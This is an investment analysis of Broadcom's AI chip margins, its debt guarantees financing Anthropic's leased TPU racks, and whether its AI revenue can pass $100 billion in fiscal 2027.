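AI chips are very profitable for Broadcom, though less so than its software. In the quarter to August 2, 2026, the semiconductor segment had a gross margin of about 67 percent, so about $67 of every $100 in chip revenue remained after production costs. Its operating margin, which also subtracts research and other running costs, was 61 percent. Software had a gross margin of 94 percent and an operating margin of 84 percent. Broadcom doesn't publish a margin for AI chips alone, but its results suggest that XPUs have a gross margin of about 60 percent.

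These are Broadcom's adjusted margins, which leave out employees' stock-based pay and the amortization of past acquisitions.

### Chips or racks?

Investors have repeatedly asked whether Broadcom will sell chips or whole racks. Selling racks would lower its gross margin, because Broadcom would resell the other companies' parts in them at little or no profit. Suppose Broadcom sells $10 billion of chips that cost $4 billion to make. Its gross profit is $6 billion, or 60 percent of revenue. If it sells the same chips in racks with $4 billion of other companies' parts, resold at cost, revenue rises to $14 billion but gross profit is still $6 billion, or 43 percent of revenue.

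Profitability came into question because Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU racks in 2025. In December 2025, Tan called the deal "a system sale", according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). On the same call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein asked whether the whole company's gross margin could fall below 70 percent. Kirsten Spears, then the chief financial officer, gave no figure, but she said Broadcom would pass through more costs for other companies' parts once it shipped more systems in the second half of the fiscal year. She expected gross and operating profit to rise in dollars but both margins to fall, the operating margin by only "a bit".

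Tan sounded much less worried in March 2026. He said an analyst who expected a 5-point fall "must be a bit hallucinating". In June, when Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank asked about racks again, Tan answered, "No rack. It's all chips," according to MarketBeat. Spears agreed that Broadcom was "in the chip business only".

That was a clear change from December. Broadcom may have kept the other companies' parts out of its revenue by handing some of its rack purchases to Apollo five days after the June call.

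Tan was less definite in September. According to Stock Alarm, he told analysts that customers usually ask for chips but some want complete racks. He was describing customers' requests, so he may not have meant that Broadcom would record the full price of a rack as revenue, and no analyst asked him to clarify.

### How far margins have fallen

Broadcom's gross margin has fallen since early 2026, while its operating margin has stayed between 66 and 68 percent. The table uses the adjusted figures in Broadcom's earnings releases and the segment margins from its calls. "Implied" marks chip margins calculated from the company's total, assuming software margins of 93 percent in the quarter ending February 1 and 94 percent in the quarter ending November 1.

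| Quarter | Gross margin | Running costs as a share of revenue | Operating margin | Gross margin on chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To November 2, 2025 | 77.9% | 11.8% | 66.2% | 68% |
| To February 1, 2026 | 77.0% | 10.6% | 66.4% | 68% (implied) |
| To May 3, 2026 | 77.1% | 9.8% | 67.3% | 70% |
| To August 2, 2026 | 75.0% | 7.1% | 67.9% | 67% |
| To November 1, 2026 (guidance) | 73% | 7% | 66% | 66% (implied) |

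Broadcom's gross margin guidance of 73 percent is 4 points below the margin it had just reported when Tan dismissed the analyst's estimate, and 5 points below the figure a year earlier. The analyst was therefore close on the size of the fall. But racks don't seem to be the main cause. If Broadcom had recorded billions of dollars of other companies' parts at cost, the chip margin would probably have dropped much further.

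### Why the gross margin fell

Broadcom's gross margin is the average of its two segments' margins, weighted by revenue. In the quarter that ended August 2, chips had revenue of $20.8 billion and a gross margin of about 67 percent, which gave $14.0 billion of gross profit. Software had revenue of $8.8 billion and a margin of 94 percent, which gave $8.2 billion. The company's total gross profit was therefore $22.2 billion on revenue of $29.6 billion, a margin of 75 percent.

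The same calculation shows that a figure given on the September call was wrong. Amie Thuener, who had succeeded Spears in June, first put the gross margin on chips at about 76 percent. That would have made the company's margin 81 percent, not the 75 percent she had just reported. She corrected the figure to 67 percent when Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked about margins in 2027 and 2028. The corrected figure also matches the segment's running costs of 6 percent and operating margin of 61 percent, which she gave on the call and which add up to 67.

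The average can fall because chips make up more of the revenue or because chips themselves become less profitable. Applying the second quarter's segment margins to the third quarter's sales separates the two effects:

| | Chips' share of revenue | Gross margin on chips | Gross margin on software | Company gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | 68% | 70% | 93% | 77.4% |
| Third-quarter sales at second-quarter margins | 70% | 70% | 93% | 76.8% |
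| Third quarter | 70% | 67% | 94% | 75.0% |

The shift from software to chips lowered the company's margin by about 0.6 points. The lower margin on chips reduced it by another 2.1 points, and the higher margin on software added back 0.3. These figures are approximate because Broadcom rounds its segment margins, which is also why the calculation gives a second-quarter margin of 77.4 percent instead of the reported 77.1. Allowing for the rounding, the lower chip margin probably took off closer to 1.8 points, still almost three times the effect of the shift away from software.

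This doesn't match what Spears told investors in June, when she forecast a third-quarter gross margin of 74 percent and said the decline reflected the mix of semiconductors and software, not "a structural change in semiconductor margin". But Broadcom expected software revenue to grow strongly that quarter, to $8.9 billion, compared with $20.5 billion for chips. At the second quarter's segment margins, that mix would have produced a gross margin of 77 percent, almost no decline. Her forecast already implied that the margin on chips would fall to about 66 percent.

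Seymore noticed the problem on the call and asked what was happening within semiconductors. Spears then acknowledged that TPUs and other custom chips have lower margins, and said that AI networking has "very rich margins" that would partly offset them. Her original statement can still be narrowly true. If Broadcom earns the same margin on each type of chip but the less profitable type makes up more of its sales, the segment's margin falls.

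In September, Thuener gave a fuller explanation, attributing the decline to the mix of chips and software, the mix of products within chips, and the growing amount of memory in XPUs. The figures support this explanation much better than the one from June.

For the quarter to November 1, the shift away from software should matter more. Broadcom expected chip revenue to rise to $26.1 billion while software stayed at about $8.7 billion. If each segment's margin stayed at its third-quarter level, this shift alone would lower the company's gross margin to just under 74 percent and account for more than half of the expected 2-point fall.

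The drop in the chip margin from 70 to 67 percent also looks less serious over a longer period. Networking made up an unusually high share of AI revenue in the second quarter, which raised the margin. The guidance for the quarter to November 1 implies a margin of about 66 percent, with AI at 83 percent of chip revenue. A year earlier, the margin was about 68 percent and AI's share was 59 percent. A 2-point decline is fairly modest for such a large change in what the segment sells.

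### What XPUs earn

Broadcom's results allow a rough estimate of the gross margin on XPUs. Between the second and third quarters, chip revenue rose by $5.8 billion, nearly all of it from XPUs, and gross profit on chips rose by about $3.5 billion. If margins on the other chips didn't change, the gross margin was about 60 percent on XPUs and about 77 percent on networking and non-AI chips combined.

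At those margins, the $115 billion of AI revenue Broadcom expects in fiscal 2027 would produce about $75 billion of gross profit, assuming $80 billion comes from XPUs and $35 billion from networking. An XPU margin 5 points lower would reduce gross profit by $4 billion. The estimate is based on a single quarter's change, and it is more likely to be too high than too low because later XPUs will contain more memory.

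### How memory lowers the percentage

Counterpoint estimates that Broadcom marks up the memory in its XPUs by at most 20 percent. At that markup, memory that costs Broadcom $100 sells for $120, which is a gross margin of about 17 percent.

The invented XPU in this table earns Broadcom $11,000 before any memory, and Broadcom then adds memory at a 20 percent markup:

| Cost of memory | Price of the XPU | Production cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
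|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $4,000 | $11,000 | 73% |
| $3,000 | $18,600 | $7,000 | $11,600 | 62% |
| $6,000 | $22,200 | $10,000 | $12,200 | 55% |

Doubling the cost of memory from $3,000 to $6,000 lowers the margin by 7 points, but Broadcom earns $600 more on each chip. This is true whether the new XPU has twice as much memory or memory makers double their prices. If Broadcom charged customers only what it paid for the memory, as Spears implied in December when she spoke of "passing through those costs", its profit would stay at $11,000 per chip and the margin would fall slightly further.

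The markup is also small compared with what Broadcom could lose on memory left over from a canceled order.

Memory also makes comparisons between customers misleading. If Google bought the memory for Broadcom's TPUs itself, as it does for MediaTek's, Broadcom's revenue and profit would fall, but its gross margin would rise.

### Is operating margin a better guide?

In September, Tan told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin" and look at operating margin, reasoning that running costs grow much more slowly than sales. Designing an XPU costs about the same whether the customer buys 100,000 or a million, so the cost per chip falls as volume rises. In the third quarter, chip revenue rose 127 percent from a year earlier while the segment's running costs rose only 22 percent, and its operating margin increased by 4.4 points.

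The accounts that include stock-based pay and amortization support him even more strongly. On that basis, Broadcom's operating margin rose from 42 percent in the quarter to November 2, 2025 to 54 percent in the quarter to August 2, 2026. Those two expenses stayed at about $4 billion a quarter while revenue grew by almost two-thirds. Amortization should fall from about $7.9 billion in fiscal 2026 to $6.8 billion in 2027 and $5.7 billion in 2028, according to Broadcom's first-quarter filing.

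The record adjusted operating margin of 68 percent in the third quarter came more from software than from AI chips. Software's operating margin rose from about 79 to 84 percent, while the margin on chips fell from 62 to 61 percent, even though chip revenue grew by 39 percent. The savings from higher volume didn't quite make up for the lower gross margin.

Broadcom has less room than before to offset lower gross margins by reducing running costs as a share of revenue. Those costs fell from almost 12 percent of revenue in late 2025 to 7 percent in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Broadcom's guidance keeps them at 7 percent in the fourth quarter, so the expected 2-point fall in gross margin would lower the operating margin by 2 points. A drop to 4 percent would offset only 3 more points of lost gross margin.

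Racks and memory distort operating margin too. In the earlier example of $10 billion in chip sales, running costs of $0.6 billion would leave an operating margin of 54 percent. Selling the same chips in racks would cut the margin to 39 percent, even though Broadcom would earn the same profit. Operating profit in dollars is a better measure of the growth's value to shareholders. It was $20.1 billion in the third quarter, up 92 percent from a year earlier, and the guidance implies about $23 billion in the fourth.

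Investors still have reason to watch the gross margin on chips. Broadcom might have to lower its prices to keep Google from giving more work to MediaTek, which would reduce the margin, as additional memory does. Unlike additional memory, a price cut would also reduce the profit on each chip. Broadcom doesn't publish XPU margins or its spending on memory, so outsiders can't tell which of the two is lowering the margin until profit growth slows.

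Broadcom could meet Tan's earnings target for fiscal 2028 with a lower operating margin. He said in September that the company was on track to earn more than $30 a share that year, when it expects $230 billion in AI revenue. If software, non-AI chips, interest, the tax rate and the share count all stay near their late-2026 levels, earning $30 a share requires an operating margin of about 63 percent, 3 percentage points below the guidance for the quarter to November 1.

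## How will Anthropic and OpenAI pay for the chips?

Anthropic is leasing its Broadcom chips from companies that outside investors set up to buy them. The investors committed $98 billion in two deals, in June and October 2026, and Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt. Both deals are for Anthropic's chips, though Broadcom designed the arrangement for OpenAI as well. Tan told analysts in September that the other four XPU customers can pay for their own chips.

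### What the labs earn and what they owe

The first gigawatt took $35 billion to finance. At that price, the 5 gigawatts Tan expects Anthropic to deploy in 2027 would take $175 billion, and OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would take roughly $45 billion. The supplier expects payment when the equipment arrives, but a lab earns that money back over several years.

Anthropic's revenue is growing very fast. The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* puts it at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue exceeded $11.5 billion in the second quarter and that sales were running at $65 billion a year by July. But the whole half-year's revenue would have paid for less than half a gigawatt of computing capacity, even if Anthropic had spent none of it on salaries or existing computing bills.

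Anthropic's reported losses look worse than its cash position. It lost $42 billion in 2025, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it had a net loss of $80.7 billion, mostly because of notes that convert into shares. The notes become more valuable as Anthropic does, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The Culled Criterion reports that Anthropic's operations generated cash in that half-year. That should reassure lenders, but operating cash flow leaves out equipment purchases.

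Anthropic also raised $65 billion from investors in May, which would buy less than 2 gigawatts.

Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger. In September, Dina reported that the company had committed to $518 billion of computing, most of which it cannot cancel. The Culled Criterion gives about $637 billion, after Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a US company publishes before selling shares to the public. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, cites $441 billion. The three figures probably cover different sets of contracts. The highest equals almost ten years of revenue at July's rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so a slowdown in demand would quickly reduce its profit margins.

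### The AI XPV platform

On June 8, 2026, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced the AI XPV platform (some transcripts call it "AI XPU"). Thuener, Broadcom's finance chief, said in September that it helps the two labs "bridge the gap between their current cash flow" and the upfront investment they have to make.

The three companies want the platform to support more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Tan's plans for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about 22 gigawatts from 2026 through 2028, so the platform would be large enough to support nearly all of that capacity. At $35 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion.

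Nobody has committed that much. Apollo describes the platform as a framework for future deployments, and the partners must raise money for each one separately. When Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen asked whether the platform would finance most of the two labs' computing capacity for 2028, Thuener said the labs would seek money from many sources and that Broadcom would help in some cases.

### How the first $35 billion works

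Broadcom had agreements to buy racks and lease them to Anthropic. In June, it transferred those agreements to a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own the racks. The vehicle borrows money in stages, buys the racks as they become available and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses Anthropic's lease payments to repay the lenders.

Apollo's funds led the lending, with Blackstone and a group of banks. Communications Today reports that the lenders passed roughly half of the debt on to other investors. The debt comes in three classes. The sizes below are from Quartz (2026) and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and the names of the banks are from Apollo (2026).

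| Class of debt | Size | Banks that arranged or sold it | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Citi, UBS | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion to $25 billion | Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley | Yes |
| B | About $4.5 billion | Not named | Apparently none |

The racks are going to AI data centers run by a company called Fluidstack. Augment lists reported locations in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

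Broadcom should record revenue when it delivers the chips, because companies normally book a sale once the buyer has control of the goods. The five years of lease payments don't go to Broadcom, so they shouldn't delay its revenue. If a chip ships in fiscal 2027, its full price can count toward that year's forecast even though Anthropic will still be paying for it in 2031. This timing is an inference from ordinary accounting practice, but it explains why the financing matters so much to the forecast.

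In return, Broadcom promised to cover Anthropic's lease obligations if Anthropic can't. Broadcom gives its maximum exposure as about $29 billion in its filing for the quarter to May 3, and Jack Adair of Melius Research cited the same figure on the September call. The exposure grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays. It peaks slightly below the $30 billion to $31 billion of A1 and A2 debt, probably because Anthropic starts paying before the last racks arrive. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can reduce its loss by taking over the lease or having the racks sold.

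### What Broadcom could lose

Thuener calls these promises "residual value guarantees". In a default, the lenders sell the equipment, and the guarantor pays the difference if the sale doesn't cover the guaranteed amount.

Suppose a vehicle buys $10 billion of racks with $8 billion of guaranteed debt, which the lease payments reduce by $1.6 billion a year. The racks lose 20 percent of their value each year, and a default lowers their sale price by another 25 percent. The last column shows the loss if the racks sell for half that price.

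| Default after | Guaranteed debt left | Resale price | Broadcom's loss | Loss at half the resale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | $8.0 billion | $7.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 1 year | $6.4 billion | $6.0 billion | $0.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 2 years | $4.8 billion | $4.8 billion | None | $2.4 billion |
| 3 years | $3.2 billion | $3.8 billion | None | $1.3 billion |

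An early default is the most expensive, and the resale price matters far more than the size of the guarantee.

Bank of America's analysts used the same rates of decline in a stress test of the June deal, according to LongPort's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom*. They estimated that Broadcom's exposure would peak at $26 billion in September 2027 and that the company would lose at most about $2.9 billion. For comparison, Broadcom's free cash flow was $13.7 billion in the quarter to August 2.

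The assumed 25 percent price drop may be too small. Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI collapsed, and then few companies would want second-hand accelerators. The bank's figures imply that the racks would be worth about $31 billion just before a default at the peak. If the price fell by half instead of a quarter, Broadcom would lose between $10 billion and $11 billion, which it could still afford.

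LongPort reports that Bank of America put Broadcom's maximum exposure at $370 billion if the platform grows to its full 20 gigawatts. If Broadcom lost the same percentage of its exposure as in the June deal, it would lose about $41 billion in the bank's scenario and $150 billion if prices fell by half. For comparison, Broadcom expects about $106 billion of total revenue in fiscal 2026.

OpenAI's racks would probably be riskier to guarantee than Anthropic's, because leftover Jalapeño chips have no obvious second buyer.

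### The $63 billion deal in October

Dina reported that by August, Broadcom was in talks to raise more than $60 billion in debt to fund chips for Anthropic and others. On September 2, Thuener said she had no new guarantees to announce. The next deal came on October 26. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), a new vehicle will buy XPUs and networking products and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in calendar 2027.

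This debt has two classes. If the vehicle runs out of money, the first-lien lenders have first claim on the equipment, and the second-lien lenders get what remains. Three banks arranged the first-lien debt, and Blackstone is providing all of the committed second-lien debt. Broadcom guarantees an amount equal to the first-lien debt.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total financing | $35 billion | $63 billion |
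| Broadcom's maximum exposure | $29 billion | About $43 billion |
| Exposure as a share of the total | 83% | 68% |
| Amount without a guarantee | About $6 billion | About $20 billion |

Broadcom backed a smaller share of the October deal, so outside investors were willing to risk more of their own money on Anthropic and its chips. But Broadcom's maximum exposures on the two deals add up to $72 billion, more than the $59.6 billion of fixed-rate debt it owed in September. Its total exposure may never reach that much, because Anthropic should be paying down the first lease while the second grows.

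The announcement doesn't give the number of gigawatts that the $63 billion would cover. At the June price, that money would pay for 1.8 gigawatts. Anthropic, Broadcom's largest customer, would then need about $112 billion more for the other 3.2 gigawatts that Tan expects in 2027, and that part of the plan would have no financing unless Anthropic has other money lined up. Alternatively, the $63 billion could cover all 3.5 gigawatts in the April agreement at $18 billion per gigawatt, a plausible price for Broadcom's products alone. Anthropic would then have to pay for the rest of the equipment some other way.

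### Is Broadcom creating its own demand?

A supplier that guarantees its customer's debt can sell more than the customer could otherwise afford. If the customer fails, the supplier has to pay back part of what it received. Critics call this circular financing because the supplier's own credit helps pay for its sales.

Campbell and Pau wrote in The Information that the June deal was "a risky move by Broadcom to boost demand for its chips". They compared it with Nvidia's financing of its own customers, but considered it riskier because Broadcom has less money. Seaport Global cut its rating on Broadcom's shares from Buy to Neutral, partly because of the company's growing exposure to customer financing, according to Investing.com's *Seaport downgrades Broadcom stock rating on AI industry limits*.

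S&P Global Ratings called the June guarantee a "debt-like obligation" with a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit, as quoted in Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*. The price of insuring Broadcom's debt against default has risen. Tony Trzcinka, a bond portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, said in Tiger Brokers' *AI Chip Financing Guarantees Push Broadcom's Credit Risk Metrics Higher* that investors were probably more worried about Broadcom's balance sheet and further guarantees than about AI in general.

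Broadcom replies that it isn't lending the money. Thuener said outside partners "independently underwrite and capitalize the assets", meaning they judge the risk themselves and provide the money. She described the guarantees as modest and low-risk, and said the platform serves demand that is "already locked in".

The first point in this reply is only partly convincing. A lender with a guarantee from Broadcom has much less reason to examine Anthropic's finances, since Broadcom will repay the loan if Anthropic can't, as long as Broadcom stays solvent. The roughly $26 billion of debt without a guarantee is better evidence that lenders made their own judgment. The guarantee covers 83 percent of a deal, so "modest" does not describe it well, though the word might be fair for the losses Broadcom expects.

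Broadcom has a better case on demand, because the guarantees didn't create Anthropic's need for chips. Anthropic already rents computing from Amazon and Google and was short of it before the platform existed. The guarantees may still influence whose chips it chooses. Tiger Brokers notes that Broadcom's strong credit lowers the labs' borrowing costs. If the guarantee reduced the interest rate by 2 percentage points, Anthropic would save almost $600 million a year on $29 billion of debt. The saving works like a discount on Broadcom's chips, except that Broadcom records the full price as revenue and takes on credit risk instead.

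### Can a gigawatt earn $30 billion a year?

Tan defended the financing in September by comparing the labs to two geniuses who need help getting to college. He said each gigawatt of computing capacity they deploy could bring in $30 billion a year in revenue.

If he is right, the leases are easy to afford. Repaying $35 billion over five years at an assumed interest rate of 7 percent would cost about $8.5 billion a year. Revenue of $30 billion would leave more than $21 billion for electricity, buildings, research and staff.

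OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt was far below that at the end of 2025. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing and annualized revenue of more than $20 billion, or roughly $10.5 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a lease like Anthropic's would take about 80 percent of the revenue from each gigawatt. Labs also use a lot of their computing to train new models, which earns nothing until they release them.

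Anthropic may be closer to Tan's figure. Its annualized revenue was $65 billion in July, but its computing capacity that month is unclear. Revenue per gigawatt would be about $30 billion if it was running 2.2 gigawatts, and $16 billion if it was running 4. Anthropic was short of computing, so it was probably using what it had intensively, which raises revenue per gigawatt. The ratio could fall once new data centers open faster than customers arrive.

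The figure will be harder to sustain as the labs grow. Anthropic is supposed to have 6 gigawatts from Broadcom by the end of 2027, and at Tan's rate it would have to earn $180 billion a year from them. Adding the 10 gigawatts planned for 2028 would raise that to $480 billion. Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts, according to Augment, and it will need revenue from that capacity too.

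Anthropic could conceivably reach $180 billion. Its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion to $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026, and would have to grow by a factor of 2.8 in the following 17 months. To reach the 2028 figure, it would have to more than double again within a year. Anthropic could afford the leases with much less revenue, since $15 billion per gigawatt would still cover the payments almost twice. Tan's $30 billion per gigawatt is therefore best read as what a lab could earn in a boom, and lenders could be repaid even if labs earn less.

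### What Anthropic's share listing would change

Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, the same day as the $63 billion deal, and plans to list its shares on Nasdaq. Tan had said in September that a listing would change the company's credit. Selling shares brings in cash that Anthropic never has to repay, which makes its lenders safer. A listed company also has to publish regular accounts, so lenders can check its finances. Both should make it easier for Anthropic to borrow without Broadcom's help.

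But a listing is unlikely to replace the leases. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, and raising that much again would pay for less than 2 of the 15 gigawatts that Tan expects it to add in 2027 and 2028. A listing also wouldn't automatically cancel the guarantees Broadcom has already given, though it should make Broadcom less likely to have to pay.

Tan said he had "less clarity" about OpenAI. If Anthropic goes public and OpenAI stays private, OpenAI may depend more heavily on Broadcom's guarantees. Its 1.3 gigawatts of chips for 2027 are already due to start arriving.

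## Is Broadcom on course to pass $100 billion?

Broadcom is on course to pass $100 billion and well ahead of the pace its March forecast required. If it met its guidance for the quarter to November 1, 2026, AI revenue has to grow only about 6 percent a quarter to reach $100 billion in fiscal 2027. It grew more than 28 percent in each of the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. The main risks are late deliveries to one very large customer and a reported cut in Google's orders.

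### Guidance and results in fiscal 2026

Broadcom (2025) gave its guidance for the first quarter when it reported results in December. The first growth rate uses the previous quarter's AI revenue of $6.5 billion, as given in BitcoinMiningStock's *Broadcom Inc. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*.

| Quarter | AI revenue guidance | Result | Difference | Growth from the quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To February 1, 2026 | $8.2 billion | $8.4 billion | +2.4% | 29% |
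| To May 3, 2026 | $10.7 billion | $10.8 billion | +0.9% | 29% |
| To August 2, 2026 | $16.0 billion | $16.7 billion | +4.4% | 54% |
| To November 1, 2026 | $21.7 billion | Due December 9 | | 30% if met |

Broadcom narrowly beat its short-term guidance three times, but the March forecast is a more informative benchmark. Steady growth of 21 percent a quarter from $8.4 billion would have been enough to reach $100 billion in fiscal 2027. On that path, AI revenue would have been about $15 billion in the quarter to November 1 and would not have reached $21.7 billion until the quarter to May 2, 2027, so Broadcom is about two quarters ahead.

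Its longer-range outlook has risen too:

| Date | Fiscal 2026 | 2027 | Fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | No figure | More than $100 billion | No figure |
| June 2026 | $56 billion | More than $100 billion | Growth, but no figure |
| September 2026 | $58 billion | About $115 billion | $230 billion |

The September increases were smaller than they look. In June, Tan said AI revenue would double from the first half of fiscal 2026 to the second. Twice the first half's $19.2 billion is $38.4 billion, which would bring the year to $57.6 billion, closer to $58 billion than to the $56 billion he gave. He also said 2027 would be "in the range of 2x" 2026. Doubling $56 billion gives $112 billion, so his June comments already implied most of the September figure for 2027.

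### Backlog and bookings

In December 2025, Tan put Broadcom's AI backlog at $73 billion for the next 18 months, through about the beginning of May 2027. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan recalled on the June call that investors had spread this evenly over six quarters, or about $12 billion a quarter.

The $73 billion backlog was far too low as a forecast of AI revenue over 18 months. AI revenue for fiscal 2026 should equal almost 80 percent of the backlog, and total AI revenue over the period should pass $73 billion by January 31, 2027, a quarter early, even if revenue stops growing. If Broadcom is on a steady path to $115 billion for fiscal 2027, it will record about $109 billion over the full 18 months, with at least a third of that coming from orders received after December.

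New orders arrived quickly. Broadcom booked more than $30 billion of AI orders in the quarter to May 3, which increased its backlog by at least $19 billion, assuming no cancellations. Sur asked whether the backlog for the 18 months to October 2027 had reached $200 billion. Tan answered only that 2027 revenue would exceed $100 billion. He gave no bookings figure in September, so the latest public number for AI bookings is six months old.

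### How much growth fiscal 2027 needs

Suppose AI revenue was $21.7 billion in the quarter to November 1 and then grows at the same rate, *g*, every quarter. Revenue for fiscal 2027 would be:

$$21.7 \times \left[(1+g) + (1+g)^2 + (1+g)^3 + (1+g)^4\right]$$

| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | No growth | 6% a quarter | 11.5% a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 31, 2027 | $21.7 billion | $23.0 billion | $24.2 billion |
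| To May 2, 2027 | $21.7 billion | $24.4 billion | $27.0 billion |
| To August 1, 2027 | $21.7 billion | $25.8 billion | $30.1 billion |
| To October 31, 2027 | $21.7 billion | $27.4 billion | $33.5 billion |
| Total | $86.8 billion | $100.6 billion | $114.8 billion |

To pass $100 billion in 2027, Broadcom's AI chip revenue has to grow 6 percent a quarter, which means adding between $1.3 billion and $1.6 billion each quarter. It grew by $5.9 billion in the third quarter, which ended August 2, and Broadcom expected it to grow by another $5 billion in the fourth. If the fourth quarter beat guidance by as much as the third did, growth of 4 percent a quarter would be enough.

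Growth will probably not be this even, since Tan expects heavier deliveries in the second half of 2027. If revenue stayed at $21.7 billion for the first two quarters, the last two would have to average $28.3 billion to reach $100 billion for the year, or $35.8 billion to reach $115 billion. A flat first quarter would therefore be disappointing, but Broadcom could still make up the shortfall later in the year.

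The fiscal 2028 outlook also suggests that growth will speed up late in 2027. Starting from $33.5 billion, revenue would have to grow by about 23 percent a quarter to total $230 billion the following year, twice the rate needed in fiscal 2027. Steady growth of about 15 percent a quarter over all eight quarters would produce the same two-year total, but with $125 billion of it in fiscal 2027. Either Broadcom expects a slow start to fiscal 2027, or its $115 billion forecast is cautious, as Tan says.

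### What a delay at one customer would do

If a large customer took all its fiscal 2027 deliveries one quarter late, Broadcom would sell it nothing in the first quarter, and the chips planned for the last quarter would move into fiscal 2028. Broadcom's fiscal 2027 revenue would fall by the amount that customer had planned to spend in the last quarter.

| Customer's share of AI revenue | Total on the $115 billion path | Total on the $100 billion path |
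|---|---|---|
| 20% | $108 billion | $95 billion |
| 35% | $103 billion | $91 billion |
| 50% | $98 billion | $87 billion |

Anthropic accounts for about half of the planned gigawatts, so it is the only customer likely to be near the bottom of the table. If XPUs make up 70 percent of AI revenue, Anthropic's half would be 35 percent of the total, and any networking chips it buys would raise its share. A full quarter's delay at Anthropic could therefore bring Broadcom's AI revenue down to about $100 billion by itself.

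This test is harsh because Broadcom would probably deliver at least some chips in the first quarter. But it is lenient if sales are concentrated late in the year, because a delay would then push a larger quarter's revenue into fiscal 2028.

### The reported cut in Google's orders

On November 20, Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Asian electronics suppliers, reported that Google had cut 2027 shipments of the TPU 8i series by about a million chips. This was about 20 percent of the series, and most of the cut fell on a more expensive version, the 8i Max, according to Eastmoney's *郭明錤：谷歌已削减了2027年博通设计的TPU 8i系列出货量约100万台* (2026). Broadcom's shares fell 11 percent, according to Seyfferth's *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen* (2026).

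Kuo's figures imply a total of about 5 million TPUs. Broadcom's outlook includes roughly $80 billion of XPU revenue from all six customers, so the TPUs would average $16,000 each if they brought in all of it. At that price, losing a million chips would reduce Broadcom's revenue by $16 billion, slightly more than the $15 billion by which its outlook exceeds $100 billion. The actual average must be lower because OpenAI and Meta account for part of the $80 billion, but the canceled chips were mostly the expensive kind. If nobody else takes them, Broadcom could plausibly lose around $10 billion or more in revenue.

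Anthropic may well take them, since it uses the same TPU. Kuo's report is also an industry survey, not an announcement by Google or Broadcom. Still, it is the most serious evidence against the $115 billion outlook since Tan gave it. If the report is right and there is also a long delay at Anthropic, revenue could fall below $100 billion.

### Why the shares fell in June

Broadcom's shares had risen more than 40 percent before the June results, according to StockStory's *Why Broadcom (AVGO) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026). Tan then repeated the forecast of more than $100 billion without raising it. The shares dropped more than 14 percent before the market opened the next morning, a loss of about $319 billion in market value, according to Rallies' *Broadcom Shares Drop 14% on $319B Market-Cap Wipeout, Analysts Buy The Dip*.

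Several analysts had been using much larger numbers than Tan's. Rasgon's and Buchalter's prices per gigawatt implied $150 billion to $200 billion for 2027. Sur suggested a backlog of $200 billion, and if Broadcom had shipped all of it by October 2027, about $163 billion would have fallen in fiscal 2027. Tan had not lowered any forecast, but "in excess of $100 billion" sounded like a warning compared with these figures.

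Sur had also expected more than $60 billion for fiscal 2026, and mistakenly thought that Tan's $56 billion meant AI revenue would fall in the fourth quarter. Broadcom had $19.2 billion in the first half and guided for $16 billion in the third quarter, so reaching $56 billion would take $20.8 billion in the fourth, 30 percent more than in the third. Some of the disappointment may have come from similar confusion.

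Competition was another reason. The investment bank Macquarie downgraded the shares to Neutral and forecast that Broadcom's share of revenue from Google's TPU program would fall from 95 percent in 2026 to 80 percent in 2027 and 65 percent in 2028, according to TMGM's *A Critical Turning Point for the AI Chip Supply Chain*. Even with the smaller share, Broadcom's revenue from the program would rise by almost 70 percent in 2027 if the program doubled that year. Macquarie raised its earnings forecasts for the company, and Bank of America, JPMorgan and Jefferies raised their price targets to between $530 and $580.

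### Why they moved little in September

Wheatley (2026), in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*, reported that Broadcom raised its outlook to $115 billion in September and gave its first figure for fiscal 2028, but that its shares slipped almost 2 percent in late trading. SentiSense's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Soars, Yet Stock Slides After Q3 Beat* mentions declines of 3 to 6 percent, measured over different periods. According to Wallace (2026), in *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Shares Up 3%*, the shares were trading at $368.56 by September 8, about 1 percent above their mid-August price.

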